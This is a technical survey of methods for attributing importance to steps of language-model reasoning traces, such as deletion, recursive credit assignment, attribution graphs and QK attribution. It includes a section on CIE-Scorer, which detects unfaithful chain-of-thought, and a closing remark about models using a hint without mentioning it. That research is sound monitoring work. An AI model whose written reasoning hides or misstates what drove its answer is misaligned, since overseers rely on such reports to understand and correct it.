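Researchers can score the steps of a finished trace without new rollouts by blocking attention, deleting parts of the text, splitting the model's activations into contributions, or taking gradients. These methods need far less computation than resampling, but they measure effects only on the text the model already wrote. A high score may therefore mean only that a step made that text more probable, and the model might have reached the same answer without the step.

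### Deleting one step at a time

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which four IBM researchers presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, divides a text into units, such as the sentences of a question and the paragraphs of a trace. Its method, AttriCoT, has one equation for each unit y_t that the model wrote:

log P(y_t | earlier text) = γ_t + Σ_i β_{i,t} · 1(unit i is present) + error

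The left side is an average over the tokens of y_t. The sum runs over all earlier units, including those in the prompt. The indicator 1(·) is 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if the researchers deleted it. The coefficient β_{i,t} is the importance of unit i for unit t.

The researchers estimate the coefficients in three steps:

1. Run the model over the full text and record the log-probability of every token.
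2. Delete one unit, run the model over the rest, and record the log-probabilities again. Repeat for every unit.
3. Fit each equation by linear regression.

Each pass shows how one deletion affects all later units, so the number of passes grows linearly with the number of units. A trace of 144 sentences with a short question would need about 150 passes, or roughly 630,000 tokens, compared with about 30 million for resampling. The model also processes these tokens in parallel instead of generating them one by one.

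With single deletions, the regression has one unknown for each distinct observation, so it fits perfectly, and β_{i,t} is just the fall in log-probability when unit i is deleted. Like attention suppression, single deletions can therefore miss the influence of a result that the trace states twice. A second version of AttriCoT also deletes randomly chosen pairs, which doubles the compute, but it performed only slightly better. One likely reason is that 100 units form 4,950 pairs, and 100 random pairs cover only 2% of them. A linear equation also can't represent that either of two sentences would be enough on its own.

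The researchers tested AttriCoT with perturbation curves. For each unit the model wrote, they ranked the earlier units by importance and deleted the top one, then the top two, and so on up to 20% of them, plotting how far the unit's log-probability fell. A larger area under the curve means the ranking found text that the unit depended on more.

The closest competitor was the KL measure from attention suppression, adapted to delete a unit instead of blocking attention to it. The table shows by how much AttriCoT's area exceeded that of the adapted measure on two sets of mathematics problems, two sets of exam questions and a set of logic puzzles.

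| Dataset | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18% | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| MATH500 | 13% | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14% | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| ZebraLogic | 1% | 4% | 0.3% | −0.2% |

AttriCoT leads consistently except on the logic puzzles, but the test favours it because its scores and the curves both measure the log-probability of the written text after a deletion. KL divergence also counts changes in the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write. The results mainly show that the effects of single deletions predict the effects of larger ones.

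On GSM8K, the competitor did better with all four models when the researchers averaged the KL divergence without taking the logarithm that Bogdan and colleagues describe. This fits the concern that averaging logarithms can hide a large change at one decisive token.

Asking a language model to rank the units worked much worse. The prompted models included the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, but on GSM8K the best of them reached between 43% and 71% of AttriCoT's area.

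AttriCoT's scores suggest that a step depends most on the few steps just before it and weakly on many earlier ones. The prompt matters most at the start of the output, then less, then more again somewhere between the middle and about 80% of the way through. The researchers think the model may be checking its answer against the question at that point, but they haven't tested this.

### When a likely continuation isn't a necessary one

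Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and begins by writing "Let's split 24 into 20 and 4." It continues with "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", and answers 408. Without that first sentence, it would usually have split 17 instead and written "24 × 10 = 240" and "24 × 7 = 168", which also add up to 408.

If deleting the plan lowers the probability of "17 × 20 = 340" from 0.9 to 0.1, the line's log-probability falls by about 2.2 nats, and AttriCoT would correctly link the line to the plan. But if 98% of rollouts reach 408 with or without the plan, the plan's counterfactual importance for the answer is zero.

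AttriCoT also scores the plan's importance for the answer, and here it can make the opposite mistake and underrate the plan. When the researchers delete the plan, 340 and 68 are still in the text, so the model remains almost certain of 408 and the plan scores near zero. That score happens to be right in this case, but it would be just as low if the model usually made a mistake without the plan, because the model could still copy from the correct calculations in the text. For the same reason, the proposal to convert to decimal in the base-16 trace would probably score low for the answer of 19 bits, even though resampling showed that it mattered more than any other sentence.

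AttriCoT therefore measures how probable the existing text is, as its designers intended, and not what the model would have written. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses forced answering, which goes a little further because the model produces a new answer, but the model still can't try the other way of splitting the numbers.

### Passing credit back to the prompt

Users often want to know which part of a prompt led to an answer. Ordinary token attribution divides the credit for an answer token among all the tokens before it, including those the model wrote. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", so crediting them is correct. But a user who asks which English word accounts for "noir" wants the answer "black".

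Nguyen describes a "self-attribution fallacy", in which a reader sees that the model's own words received most of the credit and concludes that the prompt didn't matter. The problem arises even with answers of at most 16 tokens. On 120 factual questions, a small open model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit and the question received 25%.

Even more of the credit goes to a reasoning trace, because the answer usually follows directly from its last few steps. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which Qwen3-8B had to follow a chain of variable assignments. The prompt received 19% of the credit when the model answered directly and 7% when it reasoned first. The share of relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top tenth also fell, from 26% to 9%. The explanation is plausible, but this was a single example.

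Their method, FlashTrace, passes the credit back by repeating the attribution:

1. Divide the credit for the answer among the prompt and the reasoning.
2. Treat the reasoning tokens as a new target, weighted by the credit each one received, and divide their credit among the tokens before them.
3. Add the prompt's credit from both rounds, after multiplying the second round by the share that had gone to the reasoning.

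Suppose the first round gives 0.08 to sentence A of the prompt, 0.02 to sentence B and 0.90 to the reasoning. The second round gives 0.10 to A, 0.30 to B and 0.60 to earlier reasoning. The totals are

A: 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17

B: 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.29

Sentence B now ranks above A because the model used B mainly in its reasoning. The remaining 0.54 is still attributed to the reasoning, and further rounds could pass more of it back.

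Within each round, FlashTrace works on the activations from a single run over the finished text. If y is a vector inside the model and z is one token's contribution to it, the contribution scores

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is how much the vector would shrink without that contribution. FlashTrace never deletes any text or recomputes a probability, so it is even further from measuring what the model would have written than AttriCoT is.

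FlashTrace is fast because it processes each source token's vector once, instead of once per target token. With attention weights fixed, a source token contributes the same vector to every target, multiplied by a different weight, so FlashTrace can add up the weights first. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds on a machine with five large GPUs. The fastest earlier method took over 38 minutes, more than 130 times as long.

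### Whether the recursive step helps

FlashTrace did best on tasks where the relevant parts of the prompt are known. In the variable-assignment puzzles, it placed 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of its ranking, compared with 17% to 25% for the best alternative on each version. Its advantage was smaller when the model only had to retrieve facts from a text, and in a few cases another method did slightly better. All these prompts were 1,024 tokens long.

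On mathematics and multi-step questions, Pan and colleagues instead masked the prompt in steps of 5%, starting with the tokens that had received the most credit, and measured the probability of the existing reasoning and answer at each step. A lower average is better because masking important tokens should make this probability fall quickly. FlashTrace scored 0.348 on MATH, against 0.354 for the best alternative, and 0.128 on the multi-step questions, against 0.146.

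The recursive step seems to have contributed little to these scores. On the multi-step questions, FlashTrace scored 0.127 with no recursion, 0.128 with one extra round and 0.133 with three. One extra round improved the score only from 0.209 to 0.205 on a related measure, which also depends on whether the sizes of the attribution scores match the falls in probability. Pan and colleagues nevertheless write that recursion "significantly improves faithfulness".

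The test may be a poor way to detect the benefit of recursion. It ranks only the prompt tokens, so credit that stays with the reasoning does no harm unless it changes their order. Recursion could have mattered more in the variable-assignment puzzles, but Pan and colleagues don't report results for those puzzles without recursion. The reasoning was also much shorter than the 5,000 tokens in the speed test. When they grouped traces by length, the longest group started at about 250 tokens for the multi-step questions and 400 for the puzzles.

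*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* offers better evidence for recursion. Its method, CAGE, sets negative influences between sentences to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. It then passes them back to the prompt with the formula used to prune transcoder graphs. This improved all 80 deletion scores for questions, facts and arithmetic problems in the main tables, typically by 11% to 16%, compared with using only the prompt's direct influence.

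If a method discards negative influences, a sentence expressing doubt gets no credit for making a later conclusion less likely. Like joined feature graphs, CAGE and FlashTrace can also credit text that did not affect the answer. In the multiplication example, they would pass credit from 408 to the line with 340 and then to the plan, although the plan made no difference.

### Graphs made from gradients

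*Info Lens*, an online toolbox for studying language models, includes a tool that uses gradients to draw a graph of links from earlier tokens to later ones. The tool traces the links back from the answer and removes the weak ones. In an informal demonstration, Qwen3-1.7B reasons about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph looks like an orderly path from question to answer, but the demonstration doesn't test whether the links predict the effect of removing a token.

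Such a test is useful because a gradient only shows how the probability of a token already in the text would respond to a tiny change in an earlier token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this sensitivity doesn't match the effect of a real intervention, such as deleting a word. If the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.999, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its logit is only 0.001. Gradients that pass through that logit are therefore small, even if replacing "Dallas" with "Miami" would change the answer.

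### What perturbation curves miss

Perturbation curves can't reveal the mistake in the multiplication example because they also score the existing text. Deleting the plan makes "17 × 20 = 340" much less likely, so a method that ranks the plan first for that line gets a good curve. Nguyen accepts this kind of test for studying how the prompt supports the original text, but points out that generating a new answer tests a different claim.

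Deletion also produces text that the model would rarely see. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) show in *ICE* how much this can affect the results. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether these preserved the model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. In one test of a Llama 3.2 model, an attention-based explanation beat the random sets 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted the other words, but only 42.6% of the time when they replaced them with words from other examples. In 18 of 56 tests that used deletion, the explanation did worse than random choice.

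These failures are easy to miss without a random comparison, because removing almost any text makes a model's output less probable. Basu and Chakraborty also ran preliminary tests on steps in chains of thought, with 120 combinations of model, task and measure. A standard deletion score and the comparison with random steps led to different conclusions in 44% of cases, and the standard score was more favourable in 92% of those.

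The evaluations of AttriCoT and FlashTrace compare each method with several others, but not with a random ranking. Comparing methods on the same texts removes some of the problem, since the same amount is deleted for each ranking, but it doesn't show how much better than chance the best method is. For claims about the final answer, a stronger test would resample the sentences that a method ranks highest and lowest, and check whether replacing the highest-ranked ones changes the answers more. Resampling 20 sentences per trace would take about one-seventh of the rollouts needed to resample all 144.

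## Joining sentence-level importance to feature-level circuits

Resampling can show that a sentence changed the answer, and an attribution graph can show which features led the model to produce a particular token. Together they might explain why the model wrote that sentence. Researchers have developed most of the methods this requires, but no published study appears to have used resampling to find an important sentence, traced it to features, and tested those features with new rollouts.

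### Circuits for whole sentences

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* attaches a circuit to every sentence of a trace. Its method, CIE-Scorer, keeps the graphs small by selecting a few tokens in each sentence:

1. Discard the tokens about which the model was most certain, as measured by the entropy of its prediction, H = −Σ p log p.
2. Replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and calculate a score N from the change in the sentence's meaning and the change in the model's predictions afterwards.
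3. Rescale H and N to run from 0 to 1, rank the tokens by N(1 + βH), where β sets the weight of uncertainty, and keep the top few.

The replacement test resembles resampling, but the rewriting stops at the end of the sentence. CIE-Scorer then draws a graph at the last selected token and uses only features at the selected tokens as sources. This excludes all features in earlier sentences, so the graph for sentence 40 can't show that the model used something from sentence 10.

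The links between sentences come from a separate rule. A neural network compresses each circuit into a vector x_i, and the link from sentence i to a later sentence j has the strength

A(i, j) = [1 if j comes directly after i, otherwise 0] + λ · max(0, cos(x_i, x_j))

where λ sets the weight of similarity. These links record order and resemblance, not causation.

CIE-Scorer builds a second graph by the same rule, using the model's average activations over each sentence to stand in for the written reasoning. It compares the two graphs with the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which finds the best matching between their sentences and adds up the remaining differences in vectors and links. It treats a large distance as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The researchers train the system on labelled traces to make the distance small for faithful reasoning and large for unfaithful reasoning. The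 system is therefore partly a learned classifier, and a large distance doesn't directly show that the text and the computation disagree.

The tests used traces from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. People had labelled each trace as faithful or not. CIE-Scorer classified 69% to 78% of the traces correctly, compared with 57.5% to 73.7% for the best alternative on each set. The gain was smallest on algebra, at 3.3 percentage points in the main results, although the paper's text gives 5.4. CRV, the earlier method that draws a graph for each step, ran out of memory on two of the four sets.

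Selecting tokens by entropy alone lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points, and selecting them by the replacement test alone lowered it by 6.5. Both signals helped, but the replacement test seems to be the better guide for choosing where to draw a graph.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) computes the attributions between transcoder features for one target token, then sums them by position so that each token in the question, the retrieved documents and the output becomes a node. Summing them by sentence instead would show which earlier sentences contributed to the target, but the graph would still describe only one fixed text.

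### Tracing key tokens back from the answer

In *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) trace a short chain of reasoning backwards from the answer. They use activation patching to find the five attention heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, then take the two earlier tokens those heads attend to most and repeat the process from those tokens.

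In one example, Gemma2-9B had to say whether Harry Potter could book a flight on Asiana Airlines. It wrote that he is a fictional character and that fictional characters cannot book flights, then ended with "Thus, Harry Potter cannot book a flight". On questions like this, the path typically led back from the answer, "no", to "cannot", "Thus", "fictional", and finally "Harry Potter" and the end of the question. The word "Thus" held information about the conclusion before the model stated it.

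Wang and colleagues examine how the model produced each of these tokens. They project the outputs of attention heads and MLPs onto the vocabulary. To interpret the MLPs, they also use sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sparse features. Attention heads contributed several facts about Harry Potter, such as "wizard" and "fictional", and an MLP in layer 37 of 42 then boosted the fact that suited the question.

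Knockout tests support this account. Disabling the ten most important heads reduced the probability of the expected word by 30% to 60%, compared with at most 2% for ten random heads. Disabling the layer-37 MLP reduced the probability of the chosen fact by 42%. The researchers also report correcting 93% of failure cases by adding features for the right fact. These corrections are weaker evidence about what caused the failures, because the researchers had to know the right fact to choose the features.

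The method combines a coarse path with a detailed account of each token on it, which is close to what analyzing a long trace requires. But the responses studied were only a few sentences long, and keeping two tokens at each step assumes that few connections matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss subtler flows of information. The path also has the same weakness as joined attribution graphs, because it treats "cannot" both as a word to explain and as an input to the answer, without checking what the model would have answered after a different word.

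### Why a head attends to a particular sentence

Neither method explains the attention patterns that it uses or holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains them with QK attribution, named after the query and key, the two vectors that an attention head compares.

Before a head assigns attention weights, it gives each earlier position a score. If x_q is the residual stream at the current position and x_k the residual stream at the earlier one, the score is

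s = x_qᵀ W x_k

where W is a matrix specific to the head. If we write x_q as a sum of features with activations a_i and directions v_i, and x_k as a sum of features with activations b_j and directions v_j, the score becomes

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Suppose a feature for "about to check a result" has an activation of 3, a feature for "unverified result" at an earlier position has an activation of 2, and their weight is 0.5. The pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score, which multiplies the earlier position's attention relative to every other position by e³, or about 20.

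Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph, to find which heads need explaining. This is difficult with transcoders because an enormous number of paths through different heads can connect two features several layers apart. They therefore use sparse autoencoders at every layer and compute edges only between adjacent layers. But the effects of MLPs are then no longer linear, so the edges may describe only the prompt being studied.

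The method supplied the missing step in the question about the Second World War. Some heads attended to "1945" because a "correct answer" feature was active there, and they attended more strongly when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing that feature at option B and adding it at another option changed the model's answer. However, error nodes hid most of how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

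QK attribution could in principle explain why a receiver head concentrates on a particular sentence. A researcher would take the token pairs with the most attention between a later sentence and the attended sentence, and add up the contributions of each pair of features. No published study appears to have done this for a reasoning trace, and there are three likely difficulties.

A high score at one position doesn't fully explain high attention there, because a fixed total of attention is divided among all positions. Kamath and colleagues can compute the score at every position but have no automatic way to identify which other positions matter. Several heads may also do the same job. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the prompt, they had to change the inputs to roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they kept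 the other heads from adjusting.

The words at the attended position can also be misleading. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had stored information about Zambia at the "a", and this head tends to link a country to places that don't belong with it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A receiver head might likewise attend to a sentence because of information the model stored there rather than what the sentence says.

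Luger and colleagues also found that the head behind the multiple-choice answer seems to pick out whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including in dialogues and classification tasks. A receiver head could work similarly, but they note that there is less research on heads that often attend over long distances than on other heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers another way to explain attention, by splitting the space in which a head compares positions into a few interpretable components.

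### A proposed procedure for the base-16 trace

These methods might be used to trace the change of approach in the base-16 problem. The procedure below is a proposal, and all its probabilities are invented. It would need transcoders or sparse autoencoders for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model that wrote the trace.

1. **Find the sentence.** Resampling has already identified sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666".
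2. **Find the token.** Sample rollouts after each token of sentence 13, and look for the point where the chance of a right answer rises most. Then identify a likely alternative at that point that leads to a worse outcome.
3. **Graph the difference.** Draw an attribution graph for the gap between the logits of the two tokens.
4. **Follow attention.** Find the heads that carry the strongest edges from earlier sentences, and use QK attribution to explain why they attend there.
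5. **Test the features.** Change the features just before the branch, let the model continue, and compare the answers.

Step 2 could require a lot of compute. Sampling 100 rollouts of about 3,800 tokens each after each of 29 tokens would mean generating 11 million tokens. Testing only the five positions where the model was least certain would reduce that to about 2 million. *Fork-Think with Confidence* chooses branching points this way, and *Reasoning Pattern Matters* adds the necessary check by substituting other tokens and letting the model continue.

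Suppose the branch comes after "maybe I can", where the model writes "calculate" with a probability of 0.6 and "write" with a probability of 0.4, as in "write out each digit in binary". The gap between their logits is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Many features will raise both scores simply because a verb comes next, and in a graph for "calculate" alone they could hide the few that decided between the two words. Subtracting the edge weights removes them:

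A(s → difference) = A(s → "calculate") − A(s → "write")

A feature that adds 2 to both scores gets a weight of 0. One that adds 1.2 to "calculate" and 0.4 to "write" gets a weight of 0.8.

Step 4 might lead to sentence 12, where the model proposes checking whether a leading zero affects the count, or to an earlier sentence where it calculated 20 bits. The result would be a hypothesis such as "the model looked for another method because it had an unverified result".

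The two levels of analysis then make a joint prediction for step 5. Suppose the answer is right in 70% of rollouts after "calculate" and 20% after "write", and suppressing a feature lowers the probability of "calculate" from 0.6 to 0.3. If the feature matters only through this word, the share of right answers should fall by

(0.6 − 0.3) × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.15

With 100 rollouts per condition, the standard error would be about 0.07, so 400 would be safer. A much larger drop would suggest that the feature also acts through stored activations. Researchers could check this by forcing the model to write "calculate" and comparing rollouts with and without the feature. They should also suppress random features of similar strength.

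| Step | Closest precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sentence | Bogdan and colleagues' resampling of this trace | Nothing |
| Find the token | Bigelow and colleagues' work on forking tokens | Looking for a fork inside a sentence that resampling had selected |
| Graph the difference | Wang and colleagues' comparison of rival facts, such as "fictional" and "wizard" | Using two branches with known outcomes as the target |
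| Follow attention | Kamath and colleagues' QK attribution on short prompts | Applying it to receiver heads across hundreds of tokens |
| Test the features | *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | Checking a prediction about how often the answer changes |

The last of these precedents comes closest to the whole procedure, because the researchers traced a suspicious step to a multiplication feature and then changed that feature. But they found the step with a trained classifier, not by measuring its effect on the answer, and they did not study a reasoning model.

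### Where the procedure could fail

A sentence's importance is a property of many rollouts, while a graph describes one text. This difference matters less at the branch than after it. All rollouts with the same text up to "maybe I can" have the same activations there, so one graph covers both continuations. But the graph can't show how the decimal conversion helped the model reach 19, because that happened in later text. It would also miss replacements for sentence 13 that opened with a different word and never reached this branch.

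The decision may be spread across several tokens, each raising the chance of a right answer by a few points, much like the influence of hints in Macar and colleagues' transplant experiments. Picking the largest rise would still select a token even if none mattered. With 100 rollouts per position, noise alone would make the largest of 29 differences about 0.14. Researchers should measure the chosen branch again with fresh rollouts and report how much of the sentence's total effect it accounts for.

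The model may also have formed a plan before it began the sentence. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that unexpected forks would be evidence against such planning, because the outcome would be determined as each token was sampled. If the model did plan, the graph could still lead back to features at the end of sentence 12, provided that attention carried their effect to the branch. Changing those features there would then be the better test.

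Different wordings of the same idea create another problem. "Calculate" and "compute" could both introduce a decimal conversion, and a graph of the difference between them would explain only a choice of words. One solution is to sort the candidate tokens by what follows them into two groups, G and H, and use the target

ln[ P(a token in G) / P(a token in H) ]

For small changes, this is the average logit in G minus the average logit in H, with each token weighted by its share of its group's probability. But some words belong in both groups. The recorded replacements for sentence 13 include a successful conversion to decimal and a failed attempt to convert the first few digits directly to binary. If both began with "convert", they would not diverge until several words later.

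Error nodes could end the search early. Lindsey and colleagues report in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that in many cases error nodes are too common for researchers to trace the important circuits. The method has worked best on about a hundred tokens, and sentence 13 comes nearly 400 tokens into the trace. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that transcoders can break up the geometry of a model's representations. Models seem to represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but graphs for addition show separate features for particular combinations of inputs. A graph for a problem about number bases might also fail to show this kind of structure.

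Researchers could still misread the features in a graph without gaps. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that is active on the comma before "I need to" or "I must" in many worked solutions. It is just as active in a passage about the existential dread of a melted snowman, even though it looks like a feature for reasoning. Sentence 13 also opens with a stock phrase, "Alternatively, maybe I can", so a feature that is active there might respond only to the phrase. Putting the phrase into unrelated text would help rule this out.

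### Whether the extra detail is worth having

Researchers disagree about whether a reasoning trace needs this much detail. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations list *Thought Anchors* among the alternatives to attribution graphs, as a way to find causal links within a model's output. They don't propose joining the two, but they expect progress to need a mix of tools at different levels, as in biology, so listing the methods separately isn't an argument against combining them.

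Some of their open questions also point towards one: what researchers could learn from targets other than a single logit, and how to explain why a model didn't do something else. Resampling narrows the last question by identifying an alternative the model could have chosen and showing where it would have led.

Macar and colleagues give the main argument for keeping the analysis at the sentence level. They compare a reasoning model's chain of thought to the activations in a forward pass, and suggest treating sentences as a replacement for intermediate activations. If so, a map of how sentences influence one another is already an explanation, and resampling can extend it backwards by measuring which earlier sentences made sentence 13 more likely. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which step to correct.

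Sentence-level analysis is not enough when the cause doesn't appear in the text, as when the model doesn't mention a hint it used. Features could also show what different traces have in common. If a feature found at sentence 13 makes the model try another method whenever it has an unverified result, suppressing that feature should make the model switch methods less often on other problems. The hesitation features passed a test of this kind, although researchers hadn't found them by starting from an important sentence. If the features behind sentence 13 affected only that one trace, a developer would learn little more from them than from the sentence itself.
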